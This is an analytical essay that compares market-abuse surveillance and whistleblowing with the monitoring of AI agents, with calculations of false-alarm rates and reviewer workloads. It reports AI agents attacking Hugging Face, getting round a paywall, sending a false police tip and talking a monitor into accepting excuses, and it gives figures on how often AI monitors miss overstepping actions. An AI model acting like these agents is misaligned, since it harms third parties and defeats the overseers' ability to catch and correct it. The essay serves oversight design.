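The SEC also tried to make compliance staff more independent. From December 2003 it required each fund to have a chief compliance officer who reports directly to the fund's board. The company cannot remove the officer without approval from a majority of the independent directors. The officer may still work for the adviser, because many funds have no employees of their own. GAO wanted the SEC to receive these officers' annual reports routinely. According to GAO's record of its recommendations, the SEC refused because it would have needed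 a new filing rule and was concerned about the law that limits federal paperwork. Since 2006 SEC examiners have asked about internal compliance reviews on their visits.

### The warnings about Madoff

Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, an old kind of fraud in which a manager pays earlier investors with later investors' money. H. David Kotz, the SEC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, told the Senate that the SEC had received six substantive complaints about it between 1992 and Madoff's confession in December 2008 (*Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*, 2009).

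The most detailed complaint came from Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, who submitted versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The 2005 version, titled "The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud", listed about 30 warning signs. One was that the options market was too small for the trades Madoff claimed to have made. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawmaker says SEC hindering House’s Madoff probe*, Markopolos told Congress that the SEC could have stopped the fraud when it was under $7 billion.

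The SEC carried out two investigations and three examinations, but never verified Madoff's trades with an independent party. It came close several times:

- In 1992 examiners wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which holds securities for brokers, but they got the copies from Madoff.
- In one of two later examinations, staff drafted a request to NASD for trading data and never sent it because the data would take too long to review.
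- In the other, a financial institution that Madoff said he used to clear his trades replied that his account had no activity in the period. Nobody followed this up.
- During the investigation of the 2005 complaint, NASD reported that Madoff had no options positions on a date staff had asked about. They took no further steps.

The two later examinations ran at the same time in different offices, and one team learned of the other from Madoff. Both teams were inexperienced and concentrated on front-running, which is trading ahead of customers' orders. When they caught Madoff in contradictions, they often asked him to explain and accepted his answer. Anthropic's monitors made a similar mistake when they accepted Claude Mythos 5's excuses.

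Kotz found no evidence that anyone at the SEC had protected Madoff. But the SEC's examinations did harm, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. Two press articles had questioned his returns in 2001, and consultants whose review the SEC published concluded that examiners had not properly evaluated the articles. A tip line is therefore of little use unless the people who read the tips understand the subject and have time to check the claims.

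### The four o'clock currency benchmark

In June 2013 Bloomberg News reported that currency dealers at large banks had been manipulating the WM/Reuters rates, which investment funds use to value foreign holdings. At the time, the rates for major currencies came from trades in a single minute around 4 p.m. in London. Clients often ordered currency in advance at whatever the WM/Reuters rate turned out to be. Suppose a bank has client orders for 500 million euros. If it buys the euros for an average of $1.3000, and its buying helps push the rate up to $1.3005, it makes $250,000 at the clients' expense.

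That August Bloomberg published a simple screen that looked for a sudden price jump just before 4 p.m. on the last working day of the month, followed by a quick reversal. Across 14 currency pairs and two years, this happened 31 per cent of the time. The pattern had an innocent explanation, since many funds adjust their holdings at the end of the month and their orders alone can move the price. Much better evidence came from private chat rooms, where dealers at rival banks had told one another about their clients' orders.

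In November 2014 British, US and Swiss authorities fined six banks about $4.3 billion. The FCA found that weak controls at five of them had allowed misconduct from January 2008 until October 2013, four months after the first article. An inquiry by the barrister Lord Grabiner found that the Bank of England's chief currency dealer was uneasy by late 2012 about dealers sharing such information, but had not told his superiors. As with market timing, some people knew about the problem before the scandal, but what they knew did not reach anyone who acted on it.

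### Who detects corporate fraud

Famous cases could mislead, since people remember the informant whom a regulator ignored. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) looked more systematically at 216 alleged frauds in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who started the chain of events that exposed it. In 152 cases, it was someone other than the company's management or board.

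| Who first exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
| News media | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry, such as health or energy | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Lawyers for investors | 3% |

Stock exchanges exposed none of these frauds. This is weak evidence of how well they catch manipulation, because the sample is mainly companies that misled investors, and false accounts seldom show up in an order book. The researchers also excluded market-timing cases and could not count frauds that nobody discovered. The table is still good evidence that no single official monitor finds most frauds.

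Dyck and colleagues attribute much of the pattern to access, because employees come across evidence in their ordinary work, whereas the SEC has to search for it. Money also seems to matter. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of what it recovers, and these rewards are most often available in healthcare. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds but only 14 per cent of the others. The rewards did not appear to attract more baseless lawsuits, which were less common in healthcare than elsewhere.

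People who expose fraud often suffer for it. Of the employee whistleblowers whose names became public, 82 per cent said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. These are the employees' own accounts, but auditors had a similar experience. Half of those who exposed a client's fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with roughly 15 per cent of auditors whose client's fraud came out some other way.

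### The burden of worthless tips

Since 2010 the SEC has been able to pay informants 10 to 30 per cent of the money it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts about 27,000 whistleblower tips and awards of more than $60 million to 48 people. Manipulation was the most common subject of the tips, at 28 per cent, though informants chose the categories themselves. Tips, complaints and referrals of every kind reached a record total of 53,753, according to the law firm Orrick (2026).

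About 12,000 of the 27,000 tips came from two people. *Is SEC Whistleblower Program Topping Out?*, by the law firm Carlton Fields, reports that the same pair sent about 7,000 tips in 2023 and 14,000 in 2024, while everyone else sent around 11,000 each year. Everyone else's total rose to about 15,000 in 2025. The SEC does not say how useful the pair's tips were, but at 20 minutes each, reading 12,000 tips would take 4,000 hours, or about two years of one person's working time.

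When one person complains repeatedly, it is better to group their tips, look for new facts, and send technical claims to someone who can test them. Ignoring repeat complainers would be dangerous, since Markopolos complained about Madoff three times. The first check on Madoff's options trading needed only a call to an exchange. The SEC now keeps a central log of tips and what staff did with each one, which it lacked before the mutual fund scandal.

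### Outsiders who encounter AI agents

The organisations that AI agents harm are in some ways like the traders who complained about spoofing. Hugging Face noticed the break-in of July 2026 before OpenAI did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from the state's lawsuit against OpenAI, says the company claims to have learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. In its published account, however, OpenAI says it initiated contact.

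Other victims may not realise that an AI agent was involved. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), filed by four advocacy groups against five AI companies, alleges that agents got into an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. A press report cited in the complaint attributes the false report, a tip about an unsolved murder, to an Anthropic model. A police officer could easily take the tip for an ordinary mistake. Even a victim who suspects an AI agent may not know whose it is. Developers could make reporting easier by running a shared contact point that passes each complaint to all of them.

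Users see what their own agents do, but they may have no reason to complain. The same lawsuit alleges that an agent got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. A user who gets paywalled data for free benefits from the agent's misbehavior, much as the hedge funds profited from market timing. Developers should therefore not treat a lack of user complaints as evidence that agents are behaving well.

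Outside evaluators such as METR have the skill to recognise a strange pattern, but they depend on developers for access. Zitzewitz, by contrast, could estimate the cost of market timing without any fund company's permission.

AI agents might also serve as informants. Some of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face. If developers had given these agents a direct way to alert a person and trained them to use it, a single report might have been enough to expose the attack. Nobody can be sure that agents would report honestly, and the false tip in Philadelphia suggests that people would have to check what the agents reported.

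### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. An employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the act, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person within the company. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

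These protections leave gaps for unknown failure modes. In June 2026, an OpenAI engineer worried about the agents' message board would have had trouble connecting it with 50 deaths. The employee who first notices something odd may also work on an ordinary engineering team that the act does not cover. The act does not list journalists or outside evaluators as protected recipients, although other employment laws may protect some disclosures to them.

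Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Members of the public can also report incidents to the office. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers with annual revenue above $500 million 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The Act has no whistleblower section like California's, so employees there must rely on general labour law.

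These deadlines mean the authorities learn sooner about what a developer has discovered, but they don't help the developer discover anything. California's definition of an incident is narrow. It covers deaths or injuries after someone steals or alters a model, or after a developer loses control of one, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so lawyers could argue about whether it qualifies. A voluntary channel for reporting odd events that fit no definition would be useful.

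Neither law offers informants a reward. California caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent reward would be at most $300,000. That may be small compared with what an AI researcher could lose by leaving the industry. Legal protection and a trusted reporting channel therefore matter more in AI than in fields where informants can hope for millions.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

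In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said it dismissed them over a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

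The researchers dispute this. Korbak says the company's stated reason for dismissing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups says he took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that the three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken, and that the company denies it.

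The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the findings of its investigation, and the researchers may not know everything in them. Both accounts could be partly true, because someone can break a confidentiality rule while trying to raise a genuine concern. Companies need such rules because a careless disclosure, for instance about an AI model's hacking methods, could help criminals.

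The effect on other employees does not depend entirely on who is right. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement. The company responded to that concern in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). A colleague who doesn't know exactly what the three did wrong can't tell which conversations with an evaluator are safe, and may avoid talking to evaluators at all.

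The mutual fund rule offers a partial remedy. An AI developer could require independent directors to examine the evidence and give their approval before a safety reviewer is dismissed. It could also agree in writing, before an outside investigation starts, what staff may tell the investigators, and let the investigators report any interference directly to those directors. Directors can still defer too much to managers, and they often depend on the company for information. But compliance staff at the fund companies had no such protection, and their accurate warnings over several years changed very little.

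## False alarms, missed cases and the cost of review

Worthless alerts use up reviewers' time, just as worthless tips do. An exchange or an AI developer can produce more alerts by lowering a threshold, but someone then has to read them. When harm is rare, most alerts are false positives even if the monitor is accurate.

### Why most alerts are false

Suppose a developer's agents complete N runs a day. Let b be the base rate, d the share of harmful runs that the monitor flags, and f the share of harmless runs that it flags. Of the bN harmful runs, it flags bdN. Of the (1 − b)N harmless runs, it flags (1 − b)fN. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, and N cancels out:

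precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

If 10 of a million daily runs are harmful, a monitor that detects 90 per cent of harmful runs and flags 1 per cent of harmless ones produces 9 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones a day. Its precision is 0.09 per cent, so reviewers have to read about 1,100 alerts for each harmful run they find.

A better detection rate would hardly change this, since even a perfect one would add only one true alert. The false-positive rate matters far more. For half of the alerts to be true, f would have to fall to about b × d, or nine in a million. Even confirming such a low rate is hard. If a monitor raises no false alarms on 10,000 harmless test runs, the usual 95 per cent upper limit on f is 3/10,000, which would still allow 300 false alerts a day.

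*AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026) scores AI monitors by miss rate (1 − d) and false alarm rate (f). These measures are useful for comparing monitors because they don't depend on how common misbehaviour is in the test. For the same reason, a developer also needs an estimate of b to calculate precision in live use.

### Adding a second check

The developer could pass every alert to a second monitor with the same rates and keep only the runs that both monitors flag. If their errors are independent, the second monitor flags about 8 of the 9 true alerts and 100 of the 10,000 false ones. Precision then rises to 7.5 per cent, but the developer misses about one more harmful run.

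If the second monitor makes exactly the same errors as the first, it flags all 10,009 runs again and the developer gains nothing. Most real pairs will be somewhere in between. If r is the correlation between the two monitors' alerts on harmless runs, the chance that both flag the same harmless run is

f² + r f(1 − f)

With r at only 0.1, the probability that both monitors raise a false alert is 0.00109, so about 1,090 false alerts remain instead of 100. If two copies of one AI model read the same transcript, their errors are probably much more correlated than that. A program that checks server logs and a model that reads the trajectory are more likely to make different mistakes.

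### What it costs to read the alerts

At ten minutes each, 10,009 alerts take 1,668 hours to review. If a reviewer can read carefully for six hours a day, the developer needs 278 reviewers every day. At $60 an hour, each alert costs $10 to read and each harmful run costs about $11,000 to find. If an independent second check filtered the alerts first, three reviewers could handle the rest, at about $130 per harmful run found.

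A low-precision threshold can still be worth keeping. If a typical harmful run does $100,000 of damage, and early discovery prevents most of it, finding one is worth $11,000. An alert is worth reading when the chance that it is true, multiplied by the harm a reviewer could prevent, exceeds the cost of reading it. But a developer may be unable to find 278 competent reviewers at any price.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that casts doubt on this. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user to approve each command. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected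 it 13.6 per cent of the time. The rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. But real users approve 97 per cent of these requests, which suggests that many of them don't read closely either. Full-time reviewers would presumably do better, because looking for harm is their job. But if they recognised only 5 per cent of harmful runs, they would catch about one true alert every two days, out of nine a day. A large number of false alarms can therefore cause reviewers to miss real cases.

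Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", in which an AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. It blocked 89 per cent of them. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that this is better than constantly asking people for approval, but points out that 11 per cent of the dangerous commands still got through.

Adding a human check after the AI reviewer would have improved detection very little. The AI reviewer allowed 116 of the commands. The testers would have caught about 16 of those if their mistakes had been unrelated to the AI reviewer's. They caught 6, which would have raised the detection rate from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

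### From alerts to referrals

Market surveillance teams also dismiss nearly all the alerts they receive. Markets Media's *How Nasdaq Watches for Insider Trading* (2016) gives figures for one exchange, and FERC publishes figures for energy markets.

| Programme | Alerts or reviews | Closer inquiries | Referrals | Alerts or reviews per referral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 2015 | 387,260 alerts | Not given | 689 | 562 |
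| FERC electricity, fiscal 2025 | 1,920 reviews | 36 | 10 | 192 |
| FERC gas, fiscal 2025 | 1,780 reviews | 24 | 1 | 1,780 |

Nasdaq's alerts total about 1,500 per trading day. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take 32,000 hours a year, or the working time of about 18 people.

The two organisations start counting at different points, so their ratios are not comparable. FERC's staff dismiss most results of their automatic tests before recording anything as a review, and they no longer count how often the tests trip. The gas ratio is also based on a single referral, so one more would have halved it.

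Nasdaq's low referral rate does not mean that 99.8 per cent of its alerts were false positives. Some alerts are designed to detect technical faults or company news that might require a trading halt, so they can be correct without any misconduct to refer. In 2015 Nasdaq halted trading 425 times after reviewing company announcements. It also punishes some members itself. That December it fined a trading firm, Great Point Capital, $1.05 million for manipulating the auctions that set opening and closing prices. And if one trader sets off 40 alerts in a month, the exchange may make only one referral.

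An alert can also lead to a correction. One power plant received more "uplift" in a month than any other generator. Uplift is a payment to plants whose market revenue does not cover the price they offered. FERC's staff found that the plant was offering power at close to its costs, but the market operator's estimate of those costs was out of date. The owner contacted the market's monitor about updating the estimate, and FERC closed the inquiry. Counting this alert as a false positive would ignore the outdated estimate it helped to fix.

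Closing an investigation doesn't prove innocence either. FERC's investigators closed 17 without action in fiscal 2025 because they found no violation, could not prove one, or decided that a violation did not deserve a penalty. Most of their investigations end without action, so a referral doesn't prove guilt. The share of alerts that become referrals could therefore be higher or lower than precision.

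British suspicious transaction and order reports are closer to referrals than to alerts, because firms investigate their own alerts first and report only what still looks suspicious. The FCA received 3,806 of these reports in 2025, including 3,124 about insider dealing and 679 about manipulation. Financial Institutions News (2026) adds that 302 "market observations" arrived through a separate channel, nearly 200 of them about manipulation.

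The number of reports fell from 5,926 in 2018 to 5,455 in 2019, according to MoneyAge, and ACA Group's *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report* gives 4,527 for 2024. The FCA suggested that the fall in 2019 could be due to some firms taking "more robust steps", which might have reduced misconduct. But a fall could equally mean that firms had stopped sending weak reports or had started missing more abuse. The count also depends on which trades firms have a duty to report. That duty does not extend to ordinary currency trades, which is partly why only 25 of the reports in 2025 concerned currencies.

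The FCA assesses every suspicious transaction and order report and aims to finish its first assessment within 30 days. According to its *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025), the average time from receiving a report to closing it, including any further review, was 122 days in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 80 in 2024. The FCA does not record the hours its staff spend on each report. The work seems worthwhile, since over 70 per cent of the FCA's market abuse investigations start from these reports, according to ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions*.

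An average of 80 days may be acceptable when the trading is over and the records are safe, but it would be much too long when an agent still has access to a company's servers.

### Estimating what nobody caught

Since nobody can count false negatives directly, two groups of economists have estimated them by other means.

Carole Comerton-Forde and Tālis Putniņš (2014), in *Stock Price Manipulation*, studied attempts to manipulate closing prices. They estimated that about 1 per cent of closing prices are manipulated, and that authorities detect and prosecute only a small fraction of these cases. Their method treats a prosecution as the result of two events:

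P(prosecuted) = P(manipulated) × P(prosecuted, given manipulated)

Economists can observe the share of closing prices that leads to a prosecution, but not the two rates that produce it: how often prices are manipulated and how often manipulation is prosecuted. If one closing price in 100,000 led to a prosecution, 1 per cent of prices might be manipulated with one case in 1,000 prosecuted, or 0.1 per cent might be manipulated with one case in 100 prosecuted. To estimate the two rates separately, economists need factors that affect one more than the other. For example, the end of a quarter gives fund managers a reason to raise the prices of shares they hold, but does not obviously make them easier to catch.

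Some factors affect both the amount of manipulation and its detection. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš found that a regulator's budget is one of them. The estimate is therefore only as good as the statistical model that separates the two effects. It also depends on the assumption that uncaught manipulators respond to the same factors as those who were prosecuted, so it is of little use for studying a method that has never led to a prosecution.

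Dyck, Morse and Zingales estimated how much corporate fraud stays hidden by studying former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which collapsed in 2002 after the fraud at its client Enron. Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors and faced unusual scrutiny from investors and the press. If these companies were no more dishonest than others, any extra fraud that came to light among them would normally have stayed hidden.

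In *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2024), Dyck and his colleagues concluded that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. They inferred this by comparing Andersen's former clients, which came under extra scrutiny, with other companies. Suppose fraud came to light at 9 in 100 of the former clients but only 3 in 100 other companies. If the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud, the normal detection rate is one third. If it missed some, the normal rate is lower. Dyck and his colleagues also estimated that 10 per cent of large public US companies commit securities fraud in any given year, with a 95 per cent interval of 7 to 14 per cent.

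The main weakness is the assumption that Andersen's clients were typical. The economists tested for differences between these clients and other companies but could not compare frauds that stayed hidden. An AI developer can avoid this problem by choosing runs at random for extra scrutiny. It might sample 10,000 runs, give several reviewers the full server logs as well as the trajectories, and compare their findings with the regular monitor's flags.

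Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts in August was also a burst of scrutiny, though not a random one. According to Anthropic, it covered hacking tests, many other evaluations, training runs and the logs of agents that other agents had started. The search found the four known incidents again, which is reassuring but weak evidence that it misses few, because a search that detects only half of such incidents would still find all four about one time in sixteen.

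Another way to estimate missed cases is to compare two reviewers' catches, as biologists estimate a fish population by tagging some fish and counting the tags in a second catch. If the reviewers catch n₁ and n₂ cases, m of them in common, and their errors are independent, the total number of cases is about

n₁ × n₂ / m

Anthropic's experiment can be used to test this formula because the true number of dangerous commands is known. The AI reviewer caught 937, the testers caught 143, and 137 of these were caught by both. The formula gives a total of 978, which implies that 35 were missed by both. There were actually 1,053, and 110 were missed by both. The estimate was too low because the testers were especially likely to miss commands that the AI reviewer missed. The error would be much larger for a failure mode that neither the testers nor the AI reviewer recognised.

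None of these methods works for activity outside the records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, the filters did not run on about 133 million exchanges between Claude models and outside contractors. The setting that disabled blocking also disabled the logging of flagged exchanges. These filters were designed to catch misuse by people rather than to monitor agents, but gaps in coverage reduce detection in the same way for both. If a monitor covers 80 per cent of activity and detects 90 per cent of the harm within it, it detects about 72 per cent of harm overall.

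### What is known about AI monitors' error rates

Anthropic has published some of the most detailed figures for a monitor in use. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that auto mode lets harmless actions, such as reading files, go ahead at once. A fast AI filter checks the rest and answers only yes or no. If the filter would block an action, the model reviews the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides.

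The fast filter alone wrongly blocked 8.5 per cent of 10,000 ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic's staff. Adding the second stage cut that to 0.4 per cent, but raised the miss rate from 6.6 to 17 per cent on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The second stage removed about 95 per cent of the false alarms and about 11 per cent of the correct catches. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate with both stages could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent.

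In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the AI reviewer recognised the dangerous action but wrongly decided the user had agreed to it. For instance, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" proposed code changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

If one action in 10,000 were dangerous, only about 2 per cent of the actions blocked by the two stages together would be dangerous. This is tolerable because the agent learns why its action was blocked and can usually just retry in a safer way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, a person takes over. False alarms are still common in long sessions. If the reviewer checks 200 harmless actions and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or 55 per cent. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 per cent of sessions include a block, though this figure does not measure how many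 of those blocks were correct.

An outside test gave much worse results. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 253 actions in tasks such as deleting old code branches and restarting services. The researchers varied how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Auto mode missed 81 per cent of the actions that went too far and blocked 19.8 per cent of acceptable ones.

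The published counts imply that 51 of the 115 misses never reached the AI reviewer, because auto mode had let those kinds of action through automatically, so a better reviewer could not have caught them. The true miss rate for vaguely worded tasks may differ from 81 per cent, because another AI model, Claude Opus, labelled the actions with some human checking, and people can reasonably disagree about what the user allowed in such tasks.

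Academic tests have also produced mixed results. In *SafetyDrift* (2026), an AI judge that examined agents' actions one step at a time caught 52.6 per cent of runs with a safety violation and wrongly flagged 38.2 per cent of safe runs. When the judge was also given the preceding steps, it caught slightly more violations but wrongly flagged 47.1 per cent of safe runs. The samples were small, so the increase in violations caught could be due to chance.

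| Monitor | Harmful cases caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, fast filter only (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages (Anthropic) | 83% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, outside test (BestHub) | 19% | 19.8% |
| AI judge, one step at a time (*SafetyDrift*) | 52.6% | 38.2% |
| AI judge with recent steps (*SafetyDrift*) | 57.9% | 47.1% |

These figures come from different tasks, so they can't be used to rank the monitors. Auto mode's own results, including its 89 per cent on clearly dangerous commands, show how much a detection rate depends on the choice of test cases. A rate measured on known kinds of misbehaviour may not hold for an unknown failure mode.

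Less is known about how often alerts in live use are right. Anthropic used an AI model to grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a working database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Some of the other flagged sessions contained lesser harms, so these percentages do not give the full share of alerts that were right.

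Human reviewers see only a tiny part of what the monitors process. According to rud.is (2026), a blog that summarised Anthropic's August risk report, a second-stage filter leaves about 50 trajectories a week for the company's researchers to read. SONAR gave NASD's analysts about 50 alerts a day. The monitoring also does not cover all of Anthropic's agents.

### Ways to reduce the burden

The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the threshold for flagging a run. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a small text classifier on customer-service agents that report success when they have failed. Flagging the most suspicious 10 per cent of runs caught 72 per cent of the failures, with a precision of 50 per cent. Flagging only 5 per cent halved the number of runs to review but caught 51 per cent of the failures, almost a third fewer. The published figures imply that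 precision rose to about 70 per cent.

The best AI judge in the same test caught 13 per cent of the failures when it flagged 10 per cent of runs. Choosing runs at random would have caught 10 per cent. The small classifier did much better, but it had learned from labelled examples, which do not exist for an unknown failure mode. Its precision also depended on failures being common, and about 7 per cent of the runs in the test were failures. If 10 runs in a million were harmful, the same error rates would give about 7 true alerts and 54,000 false ones.

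A higher threshold is particularly risky for unfamiliar behaviour, which may resemble known misconduct only slightly and so receive a middling score. Staged review reduces the amount of reading without requiring the first monitor to be so selective. An inexpensive filter with a low threshold screens every run, and slower reviewers examine those it flags. However, the harmful runs missed at each stage add up. If each of three stages keeps 90 per cent of the harmful runs it receives, only 73 per cent remain after the third. Developers should therefore have people regularly read some of the runs that each later stage rejected.

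Reviewers can estimate how much harm every stage has missed by reading a random sample of unflagged runs. If they read n runs and find no harm, they can be 95 per cent confident that the rate of missed harm is below about 3/n. At 50 runs a day, a year of clean results would put the rate below one in 6,000. That sample is too small to confirm that a monitor misses only one run in a million, but even a small sample can reveal common problems such as the OpenAI agents' message board.

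AI reviewers can do most of the reading without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment, the AI reviewer's block rate stayed the same however long the session lasted. Developers can also improve an AI reviewer quickly. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked auto mode and shared some of its successful attacks with Anthropic, which then strengthened the system. On a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had not seen, the strengthened system caught about half of those that had previously succeeded and missed about 2 per cent of those that had previously been caught. This suggests that the changes helped against variants of the same attacks, but it is little evidence of how the system would handle an entirely new kind.

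What a reviewer sees matters as much as which model it uses. Auto mode's reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to accept an excuse, as Claude Mythos 5 persuaded another monitor to do. When Anthropic added the explanations and the results of the agent's actions, the reviewer got worse at recognising when an agent had overstepped. When Anthropic also removed the user's messages, the reviewer missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly requested.

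A developer could combine this reviewer with one that reads only the agent's reasoning, which may reveal a problem with an action that looks harmless. Before relying on the pair, the developer should plant known harmful runs among ordinary ones and count how many both reviewers miss. A developer can plant as many of these test runs as it needs, but a regulator would find it hard to stage fake manipulation in a live market without misleading real investors.

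## From unexplained pattern to judgement and new rule

A reviewer can confirm that an alert is accurate and still not know whether the behaviour it flagged was wrong. Earlier cases mostly settle that question when the scheme is familiar, but when it is new, somebody has to rule out innocent explanations and then decide whether the behaviour they don't explain breaks a rule. Regulators did this for JPMorgan's electricity bids in California and are still doing it for Jane Street's index trading in India.

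### The test for innocent explanations

FERC's staff first consider ordinary market explanations, such as a shortage or a blocked pipeline. FERC describes an inquiry into a company that sold a great deal of power at a loss for a month at Palo Verde, a trading hub in Arizona. The company also held a larger financial position that gained if the price there fell, so it had a motive to manipulate the price. Staff checked whether it had traded as a manipulator probably would. They found that it had not behaved like this in other months, its average price was close to everyone else's, and it had not traded suspiciously early. Its share of sales looked large because few others were trading at the hub that month, and staff closed the inquiry.

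If the data don't explain the trading, staff question the trader. Another company sold gas cheaply for one weekend while adding to a position that would profit from low prices. It said that a regular customer had returned unwanted gas at short notice, and that a storage site which might have taken it was restricting deliveries. An answer like this is useful because staff can check part of it against someone else's records.

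The third step is referral. Investigators who think they have found a violation show the company their preliminary findings and evidence from third parties, and sometimes change their minds after reading its reply. If they drop a case because the rule was vague, they can pass that concern to the FERC offices that deal with market rules, so an odd pattern can lead to a better rule even when nobody did anything wrong.

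Some referrals come from market monitors, specialists who each watch one regional electricity market. Skucas (2026), in *What 2025 Enforcement Actions Show About FERC's Priorities*, reports that 16 of their 22 referrals in 2025 led to further inquiries. A far smaller share of reviews by FERC's own electricity surveillance staff did. Monitors have usually done the first round of checking before referring a case, so the gap is weak evidence of which group is better at surveillance.

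This test can miss misconduct or flag innocent conduct. A plausible explanation may be wrong, as when researchers first attributed the backdating pattern to well-timed grants. Staff may also fail to find an innocent explanation because they lack the relevant facts. The gas company's sales looked manipulative in FERC's data because the data did not include gas the company had bought.

### Broad bans and specific rules

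After investigators rule out innocent explanations, they still have to identify which rule the conduct broke. FERC's main rule against manipulation is very broad, forbidding any scheme or course of business that operates as a fraud, if the trader acted with the required state of mind and the conduct was connected with FERC-regulated energy trading. Congress gave FERC this power in 2005, after the energy company Enron exploited California's market.

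The argument for such a ban is that nobody can list every fraud in advance. In 2004 FERC argued that a regulator limited to listed offences could only pursue "last year's misconduct", and in 2006 it decided that "no list of prohibited activities could be all-inclusive". Many of FERC's largest cases have involved no breach of a specific market rule.

One argument for specific rules is that they give traders fair warning. A trader or a computer can check a planned trade against a rule such as "do not offer more than twice your cost". Under a broad ban, the trader has to guess how an official will later judge the trade, and may give up an honest strategy that would have made the market work better. *Ferc targets power market gaming with JP Morgan fine* reports that when FERC penalised JPMorgan in 2013, compliance specialists and former FERC officials said that exploiting flaws in a market's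 design might previously have been considered legal.

Specific rules are also quicker to enforce, because they usually don't require proof of intent. Skucas describes two FERC cases that appeared to end in 2025, one after more than a decade of litigation and the other after nearly nine years. In the first, a bankruptcy court ordered the defendant's estate to pay $25,000.

The intent requirement partly addresses the complaint about fair warning, because a trader who stumbles into a loophole has not committed fraud. But it doesn't help an honest trader whose purpose is hard to prove. On balance, a broad ban seems necessary for punishing new schemes but a poor tool for stopping them quickly, which the California grid operator needed to do.

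### JPMorgan's electricity bids

In 2010 JPMorgan's energy-trading business was offering electricity from two gas-fired generators in southern California, and it was due to take control of more. The generators usually cost more to run than the market paid for their electricity. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) explains how the traders made them profitable.

Each day, generators submitted offers for the next day to the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid and its electricity market. The operator's software chose among the offers. Each offer included a price, capped at twice the estimated cost, for running the plant at its lowest stable output, and another price for any electricity above that level. If a chosen plant's market revenue was less than its offer, uplift covered the difference.

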